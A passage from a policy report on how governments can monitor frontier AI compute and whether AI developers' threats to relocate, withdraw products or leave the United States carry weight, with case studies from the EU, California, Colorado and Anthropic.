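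Other countries could afford to copy the institute. The evaluator METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which is less than two days of Anthropic's Colossus lease at its maximum price. Hiring is probably harder than funding, because the same people can earn far more at a developer. Evaluators also need strong security. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they got no sensitive information.

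### Watching data centres from far away

Governments can learn something about data centres without anyone's consent. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a gigawatt site needs enough cooling equipment to remove about a gigawatt of heat. Satellites can photograph that equipment, as they did at Huawei's Horinger site. Other methods can reveal some of what satellite images don't show.

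| Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Construction, cooling equipment and approximate power | Which chips are inside, who uses them and for what |
| Electricity records | How much power a site uses, and when | Power that the site generates itself; the purpose of the computing |
| Customs records | Chips and servers entering a country | Domestic chips, undeclared shipments and the final building |
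| Chip location checks | Whether a chip is roughly where its owner says | Chips that don't answer; who is using the chip |
| Reports by cloud companies | Who rents large amounts of compute | Developers that own their chips; the real customer behind a front company |

Most compute can't be found through public information alone. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that the roughly 500 large systems it found represent only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. It found a larger share, about half, of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs.

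None of the physical methods can show whether a developer has crossed a legal threshold. The three state laws set theirs at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which ModelCo could complete in about a month with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. If it spent that month answering customers' questions instead, the building would look the same from space. Its electricity use might fluctuate differently, but the batteries that protect the grid would hide some of the difference. Officials would need ModelCo's records, or those of its cloud provider, to know which it had done.

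President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs and computing clusters, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In 2024 the Commerce Department also proposed requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models, but it had not finished the rule by the end of 2025. The November 2026 limit on serving Chinese companies gives data centres a narrower reason to keep track of their customers.

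A government learns more by comparing several kinds of records. If customs data show 100,000 chips arriving in a country, and analysts using satellite images find data centres with enough power for only 60,000, officials know to ask about the other 40,000. The chips may be in a warehouse, in a building the analysts missed or in another country. To find out, the officials would need help from the importer or permission from the host government to send someone to look.

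## Do threats to leave work?

A company that dislikes a rule, or the inspections that come with it, can threaten to leave. Politicians take these threats seriously because frontier developers bring jobs, tax revenue and products that voters use. But companies use "leaving" to mean four different things, and each frees them from different laws.

### Four ways to leave

| What the company does | What it escapes | What still applies |
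|---|---|---|
| Moves its headquarters | Rules for companies based there; easy access to its executives and files | Rules for anyone who sells there; local law at its data centres |
| Withdraws a product | Rules on selling that product, from then on | Fines for what it did before; rules on its other products |
| Builds its next data centre or office elsewhere | Permits, taxes and conditions for the site it didn't build | Everything that applied to it already |
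| Moves staff | Employment law and limits on work in the old location | Rules on the company and its models; export law on what the staff take with them |

If ModelCo moved its headquarters from San Francisco to Austin, it would still have to follow California's frontier AI law as long as it had customers there. If it moved to Toronto but kept its Delaware charter, it would still be an American company. Even if it reincorporated in Canada, the US might still tax it as an American company, because US law generally does so when the old shareholders own at least 80% of the new foreign parent.

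The surest way for a company to escape a market country's rules is to withdraw its product, but it then loses its sales there. Putting its next data centre elsewhere usually costs much less, and the company does not have to announce the decision, so a state may never learn that it lost a site because of a particular law. A company can also blame a law for a decision it really made because of land prices.

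Sometimes leaving would not free the company from the rule. Suppose California regulates every chatbot that Californian children can use. ModelCo can't avoid the rule by moving its head office to Austin, but it can punish California by taking jobs and tax revenue away. Once the law has passed, carrying out a threat to leave would cost ModelCo money, and its only gain might be that politicians would believe its next threat.

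### When leaving pays

A simple model shows what makes a threat believable. It is only an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Let B be what the rule costs the company each year, T the number of years it lasts and C the cost of moving. Let q be the chance that the home country blocks the move, and P the penalty if it does. The company pays C whether or not the move succeeds. Leaving pays only if

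(1 − q)BT − C − qP > 0

Suppose a rule costs ModelCo $2 billion a year for five years, moving costs $2 billion and the penalty for a blocked move is $5 billion. If nobody can block the move, ModelCo saves $10 billion and gains $8 billion after moving costs. Each percentage point added to q, the probability that the move is blocked, cuts the expected gain by $150 million, made up of $100 million in lost savings and $50 million in penalties. ModelCo therefore expects to lose money by leaving once q exceeds 8/15, or about 53%. At 50%, it still expects to gain $0.5 billion, but at 60% it expects to lose $1 billion.

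In the model, moving frees ModelCo from the whole rule, and the new location does not adopt the same one. The first assumption is often wrong. If four-fifths of the rule's cost comes from duties that depend on where ModelCo's customers are, moving saves only $2 billion over the five years. That just covers the cost of moving, so leaving would not pay even if nobody tried to stop it.

The chance that a company's move will be blocked depends on which government it threatens to leave. California has no general power to stop a company from moving to Texas, so the chance is close to zero. The US government has several ways to stop a company from moving to France. A threat to leave California is therefore easier to carry out than a threat to leave the United States, although moving between states also escapes less regulation.

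A bluff can still work if lawmakers misjudge these numbers. Suppose ModelCo's lawyers privately put the chance of a block at 70%, so that ModelCo would lose $2.5 billion on average by leaving. A lawmaker who puts the chance at 20% would expect ModelCo to gain $5 billion on average, and would believe the threat. Lawmakers may also overestimate B, since much of what they know about a rule's cost comes from the companies that would pay it.

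Even a lawmaker who suspects a bluff may give in. If there is a 10% chance that a state will lose $1 billion a year in taxes, the expected loss is $100 million a year. A lawmaker who cares only mildly about the rule may not want to take that risk.

### OpenAI's remark about Europe

In May 2023, while the EU was negotiating its AI Act, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters in London that the company could "cease operating" in Europe if it was unable to comply. He also said he had heard that the EU would soften the draft.

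European politicians responded angrily. Malay Mail (2023) reported that Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, wrote that there was "no point in attempting blackmail". Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the law, said that systems that could not meet basic safety and transparency requirements were not fit for the European market, according to The Decoder (2023).

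Altman retracted the remark two days after making it. He wrote in a tweet quoted by DW (2023) that OpenAI was excited to keep operating in Europe and had "no plans to leave". The EU adopted the Act the following year, which included duties for general-purpose models, and OpenAI later signed the accompanying code of practice.

OpenAI's threat to leave the EU was hard to believe because leaving would have meant losing hundreds of millions of potential customers to Google over a law that had not yet passed. The EU passed the law and OpenAI stayed, though it may still have influenced the final text through ordinary lobbying.

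### Products that companies did withhold

Companies have held back individual products from Europe much more often than they have left. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the AI policy research group GovAI, examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026, and compared each with the American release. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the models in the EU (about 41) and 7% in Britain (about 26).

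The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases they found to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially its limits on training with personal data. Models that handle images, sound or video had more trouble than text models. The researchers had to infer the reasons from public sources, which may exaggerate the role of regulation because a company would rather blame a regulator than admit that its product wasn't ready.

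Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, more than any of the other three companies. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model, but European developers could build applications with it from the first day. Britain never waited for the highest-ranked model, although its data protection law is similar to the EU's. GovAI thinks this is probably because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models.

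Delays became less common over time, and the researchers found none among public releases in the first five months of 2026. Clearer guidance and the companies' growing need for revenue may have helped. The study found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays, but the study ended before the Commission could enforce the Act's rules on these models.

Other AI products have also been released in Europe after a delay. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in Europe in late February 2025, according to Euronews (2025).

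Neither Apple nor the Commission gave way in their 2026 dispute over Siri AI, Apple's new assistant. On 8 June, Apple announced that it would not bring Siri AI to iPhones and iPads in the EU that year. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest technology platforms, requires Apple to give rival assistants equal access to its devices. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026) argues that this access would let other companies' AI read users' messages and make purchases without adequate protection. Apple had offered to launch Siri AI immediately and give rivals access through a new intermediary program over 18 months.

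The Commission regarded the offer as a request for an 18-month exemption, during which no other assistant would have an equal chance. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called EU law "non-negotiable" and said Apple alone had decided to withhold Siri AI (Chan 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the matter by video on 30 June, but the launch was still blocked afterwards (Stanciuc 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). In August the two sides still disagreed about who was responsible (Lefebvre 2026, *Siri AI en Europe*).

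In the EU, Apple withdrew Siri AI only from iPhones and iPads, and kept it on Macs, because the law's access rules cover the operating systems of the first two but not the Mac's. Apple could also carry out its threat without losing many sales, since most Europeans who want an iPhone will buy one without the new assistant.

### OpenAI's restructuring and California

California had unusual power over OpenAI in 2025 because the company began in 2015 as a charitable nonprofit. The nonprofit later set up a business to raise money, and by 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn that business into a more conventional company. A charity must use its assets for its charitable purpose, so the attorneys general of California, where OpenAI operates, and Delaware, where its nonprofit is incorporated, could challenge the plan. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street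 Journal* reported that opposition to the plan threatened $19 billion of funding.

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if the state blocked the plan. The Journal's unnamed sources described the move as a "last-ditch" option, according to SFist (2025). OpenAI denied the report, telling the San Francisco Chronicle that it was proud to be a Californian company and had "no plans to leave" (Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025)).

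Leaving California would have been a poor way for OpenAI to escape the state's review. California supervises charities that do business or hold assets there, even if they are incorporated elsewhere. Wherever it put its offices, OpenAI would also have needed Delaware's attorney general not to object. Her review had already lasted more than a year, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

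Both attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead in late October. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI keeps the headquarters of the nonprofit and the new company in California, subject to their boards' legal duties. If those boards decided that a move served OpenAI's mission, the nonprofit would have to give the attorney general 21 days' written notice before consenting to it. The agreement does not let him veto the move, though he reserved his other legal rights.

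Other parts of the agreement give California more influence. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI must warn the attorney general before materially changing the committee's powers. On safety and security, the new company's board may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every three months.

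If OpenAI proposes to move its headquarters or change who controls the company, the attorney general can hire experts to review the plan at OpenAI's expense. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and neither side can end the agreement alone. No California law gave the state this much say in how a developer governs itself. But the safety committee belongs to OpenAI, and the state itself cannot stop a release. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics considered the deal full of loopholes.

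It is hard to tell whether the talk of leaving helped OpenAI. The company got its restructuring, and Altman promised to stay. The reports would have made that promise more valuable to California's officials if they were worried about losing the headquarters. But the threat did not frighten the state into approving the original plan, and OpenAI accepted conditions.

California had this power because OpenAI needed the state's approval for a particular transaction, and investors were waiting for it. The state will rarely be in that position again. Anthropic, Google and Meta have never been charities, so the attorney general has no similar review to use against them.

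### Newsom's vetoes

In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned California's legislators that SB 1047 would lead "world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state" (MPR News, 2024). The bill would have required safeguards against catastrophes and made developers potentially liable for any that occurred. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, but a year later he signed SB 53, a transparency law. CalMatters (2025) describes SB 53 as one of several proposals that became law in a weaker form after the industry fought them.

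The industry used a similar argument against AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, violence or sexual conversations. Wong (2025) reported in the Los Angeles Times article *STATE YIELDS ON AI LAWS* that technology companies had told politicians to back down or they would leave. Activists thought the threat had worked. Jim Steyer, whose organisation Common Sense Media sponsored the bill, described the companies' message as a threat "to hurt the economy of California".

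Newsom vetoed the bill in October 2025. PYMNTS's *Newsom Veto Signals Growing Caution on Implementing AI Regulations* (2025) attributes the veto to concern that companies would leave the state, but Newsom's veto message, reproduced in the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025), does not mention this. In it, he warned that the restrictions were so broad they might lead to a total ban on minors using these products. A coalition of opponents had likewise told legislators that nobody could comply without excluding every user under 18, and CCIA (2025), a technology trade group, complained about vague definitions in a letter to Newsom.

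The argument about a ban would explain the veto without any threat to leave, though Newsom may have had other reasons that he didn't put in writing. The argument was a serious one, because no developer can guarantee what a general-purpose chatbot will say. Newsom also signed a milder law, SB 243, which requires chatbot companies to have procedures for users who express suicidal thoughts.

A company couldn't have escaped AB 1064 by moving its headquarters, because the bill applied to chatbots offered to children in California. The threat to leave was therefore mainly a threat to punish the state, and it was never tested because Newsom vetoed the bill. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all stayed after he signed SB 53 and SB 243. This suggests that modest AI laws do not drive them away, but it is weak evidence of how they would have reacted to a much stricter one.

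### Colorado rewrites its law

In 2024 Colorado passed a law to prevent AI from discriminating in important decisions, such as hiring and healthcare. Companies objected that it was unworkable, and by early May 2026 legislators were considering a narrower replacement, Senate Bill 189. The bill would delay the law, simplify companies' duties and temporarily let them correct violations before facing penalties.

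More than 300 business leaders had argued that regulation was pushing companies out, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado, Once a Startup Haven, Now Faces Exodus* (2026). Blake Scholl, who runs the aircraft company Boom Supersonic, said "We might leave" and that Texas and North Carolina would welcome it. Brianna Titone, one of the law's sponsors, dismissed such threats as "a scare tactic". Governor Jared Polis said that far more companies were arriving than leaving.

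One large company, the data analysis software maker Palantir, did move its headquarters out of Colorado, from Denver to Miami, in early 2026. It mentioned Colorado's AI law as a possible burden in its securities filings. Palantir had moved to Denver from California only six years before, so it may find moving easier than most companies do. The law covers companies that do business in Colorado, so Palantir would still have to follow it when serving customers there.

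The wider evidence of an exodus is weak. A chamber of commerce report linked lost jobs to 98 companies since 2019, but that period began five years before Colorado passed the AI law. The total also includes companies that considered Colorado but chose somewhere else. They may have had other complaints, such as the state's environmental reviews and sick leave rules.

Threats to leave were only one source of pressure on Colorado's legislators. Elon Musk's xAI had sued to overturn the law, and the US Justice Department joined the case in April. Polis generally agreed with the White House that federal law should override state AI laws. Legislators might have rewritten the law even if no company had threatened to leave.

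State politicians in these cases seem to have been more willing to compromise than the European Commission was with Apple. One reason may be that California and Colorado risk losing offices, whose staff pay taxes and vote, whereas the EU loses access to an assistant that Apple may release there later.

### Could a frontier developer leave the United States?

*Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, argues that the president could stop a developer from leaving the country and probably would. It considers a company that wants to escape American control completely, perhaps because of a strict new law or because the government is using its power against the company. Such a company would have to move its chips, staff, money and model weights. If it kept renting computers from Amazon, the US government could order Amazon to cut it off.

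The argument begins with the president's legal powers. The government could refuse to license exports of the company's own chips and use emergency economic powers to block the payments needed for the move. Neither step needs a vote in Congress, and executives who defied the orders could go to prison.

A company could not avoid these powers by leaving secretly. Hundreds or thousands of employees would know about the plan, and so would banks, landlords and shipping firms that could face penalties for helping. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier developer would need to move perhaps a million or more.

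The company could instead abandon its American property and start again with its staff. Redwood thinks it would then lose its place among the leading developers. It would lose its data centres and American investors, and any large international bank that served it would risk its own American business. The US government could also press chipmakers not to supply it.

Redwood expects a president of either party to use these powers, since both parties treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. It compares the departure of a frontier developer to Lockheed Martin, the arms manufacturer, announcing a move to Canada. Blocking a developer's move would also be easier than nationalising the company, because nationalisation would probably require Congress to act.

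The June 2026 order against Anthropic supports this prediction. Officials willing to shut down two models worldwide over a jailbreak would probably act at least as firmly to stop the whole company from leaving. China has also used its power over founders to undo the foreign takeover of Manus. In the earlier example, if the chance of a block were 90%, ModelCo would expect to lose $5.5 billion by trying to leave.

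One commenter on the essay asked why a government that allows Nvidia to sell chips to China would prevent a company from moving to Europe. The author replied that chip sales bring profits to American companies, while losing a frontier developer would send some of those profits to another country. An American government can also stop the chip sales later, but would find it difficult to make a company return.

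Another objection is that a company could leave slowly, moving its headquarters first while it keeps renting American data centres and puts each new batch of chips abroad. This objection has some force because AI companies add computing power quickly. If a developer's compute tripled every year, the chips it has today would provide only a ninth of its compute after two years.

But the developer would have to build the other eight-ninths abroad. If it started with 1 million H100-equivalents, roughly what Anthropic used at the end of 2025, it would have to install 8 million abroad in two years. That is more than twice the combined compute of every country except the United States and China at the end of 2025. The developer would also be buying American-designed chips throughout, so the government would have two years to notice and block the sales. In November 2026, President Trump threatened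 to tax foreign data centres even though companies were only expanding abroad, not leaving.

The model weights are harder to keep in the country. Redwood assumes that moving them would be illegal, but a commenter doubted that export rules covered them. The published rules have not covered them since November 2026, so a company could send a copy to Norway in minutes, before the Commerce Department could forbid it by letter. The company would still need chips in Norway to run the model and many more to train the next one.

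Staff can also leave one at a time. Former employees of Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in France, and the US government did not stop them. The author accepts that researchers can leave, but expects them to struggle without their old employer's chips, money and model weights.

Some commenters thought the company would have nowhere to go. The EU has its own strict rules and depends on American technology, few American developers would choose China, and smaller countries depend on one of the large powers. Others suggested Canada or Saudi Arabia, but both also need American chips. Money would be a problem too. One commenter cited figures showing that American start-ups received $340 billion of venture capital in 2025, compared with $58 billion in Europe.

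Redwood concludes that developers cannot gain bargaining power by threatening to relocate. This is probably right about threats to leave the United States, if officials understand their own powers. It does not apply to threats to leave California or to keep a product out of Europe, because the US government has little reason to block either move.

### Governments that invite Anthropic

Some European politicians have invited a developer to Europe. In March 2026, after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Matthias Mieves, the digital policy spokesman of Germany's Social Democrats, urged his government and the European Commission to offer the company a home. He suggested a base in Berlin, Paris or Munich, investment from European pension funds and a guarantee that European governments would work with Anthropic.

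Daniel Abbou, the head of Germany's AI industry association, called this a "very, very nice idea" but an unrealistic one, according to DW's *AI* (2026). He feared that moving could endanger the company's contracts and funding, because the company depends on American investors, cloud companies and financial markets. Mieves admitted that the plan would probably fail and said he wanted Europeans to think bigger.

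European investment in Anthropic would also have been expensive. The company was worth about $380 billion in March, so even a 10% stake would have cost about $38 billion.

Austria made a similar proposal in June, after the American export order cut Europeans off from Claude Fable 5. Its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, asked the Commission to explore "the strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". He offered legal certainty, access to the European market and capital. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) notes that he did not say whether he wanted a subsidiary, an ownership stake or an arrangement to keep data in Europe.

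The Decoder's *EU seeks AI independence as Austria proposes luring Anthropic to Europe* argues that Anthropic is unlikely to move, because the company is patriotic and President Trump might retaliate. But it says Europe has some influence, because American developers need European revenue to help pay for training and data centres.

Europe's gain would depend on details that Pröll left open. A subsidiary in Vienna would put its staff and offices under Austrian law, but the American parent company would still have to obey an order to switch off a model. An ownership stake might give Europeans a vote on the company's plans, but shareholders can't overrule the Commerce Department. If the headquarters and charter moved too, the United States would lose its claim to regulate Anthropic as an American company, but it could send the same order to Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing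 power.

Toma (2026), in *You Can't Regulate Your Way to AI Sovereignty*, points out that a government can have power over a developer by controlling just one essential input. American companies have around 70% of Europe's cloud market, so renting servers in Frankfurt instead of Virginia may not change who can cut a developer off. Toma sees some irony in politicians inviting AI companies to Europe by advertising its stable laws, because critics had long expected European regulation to repel those companies.

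At the end of 2025, Anthropic was using about as much compute as all of Europe had. To bring the whole company over, Europe would have had to give it nearly every AI chip on the continent or persuade the US government to allow the export of a million more. Anthropic would still have had to pay for its existing contracts with American cloud companies.

Abbou thought it more practical to set up a European research laboratory with Anthropic. The laboratory could keep some researchers from moving to America. Britain may get something similar without persuading the company to move, since Anthropic was already planning a London office for 800 people. Britain would gain jobs, expertise and authority over the work done there, but it would not be protected against an American shutdown order.

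A European government that mainly wants reliable access could try to buy a copy of a model instead of getting the company to move. If a European firm held the weights and ran them on chips it already owned, an order to Anthropic would not switch that copy off. But Anthropic would have to trust the firm with its most valuable property, and the US government could forbid the transfer or make it conditional on a promise to obey later orders. The government could also stop Anthropic from sending newer versions, which would leave the copy increasingly out of date.
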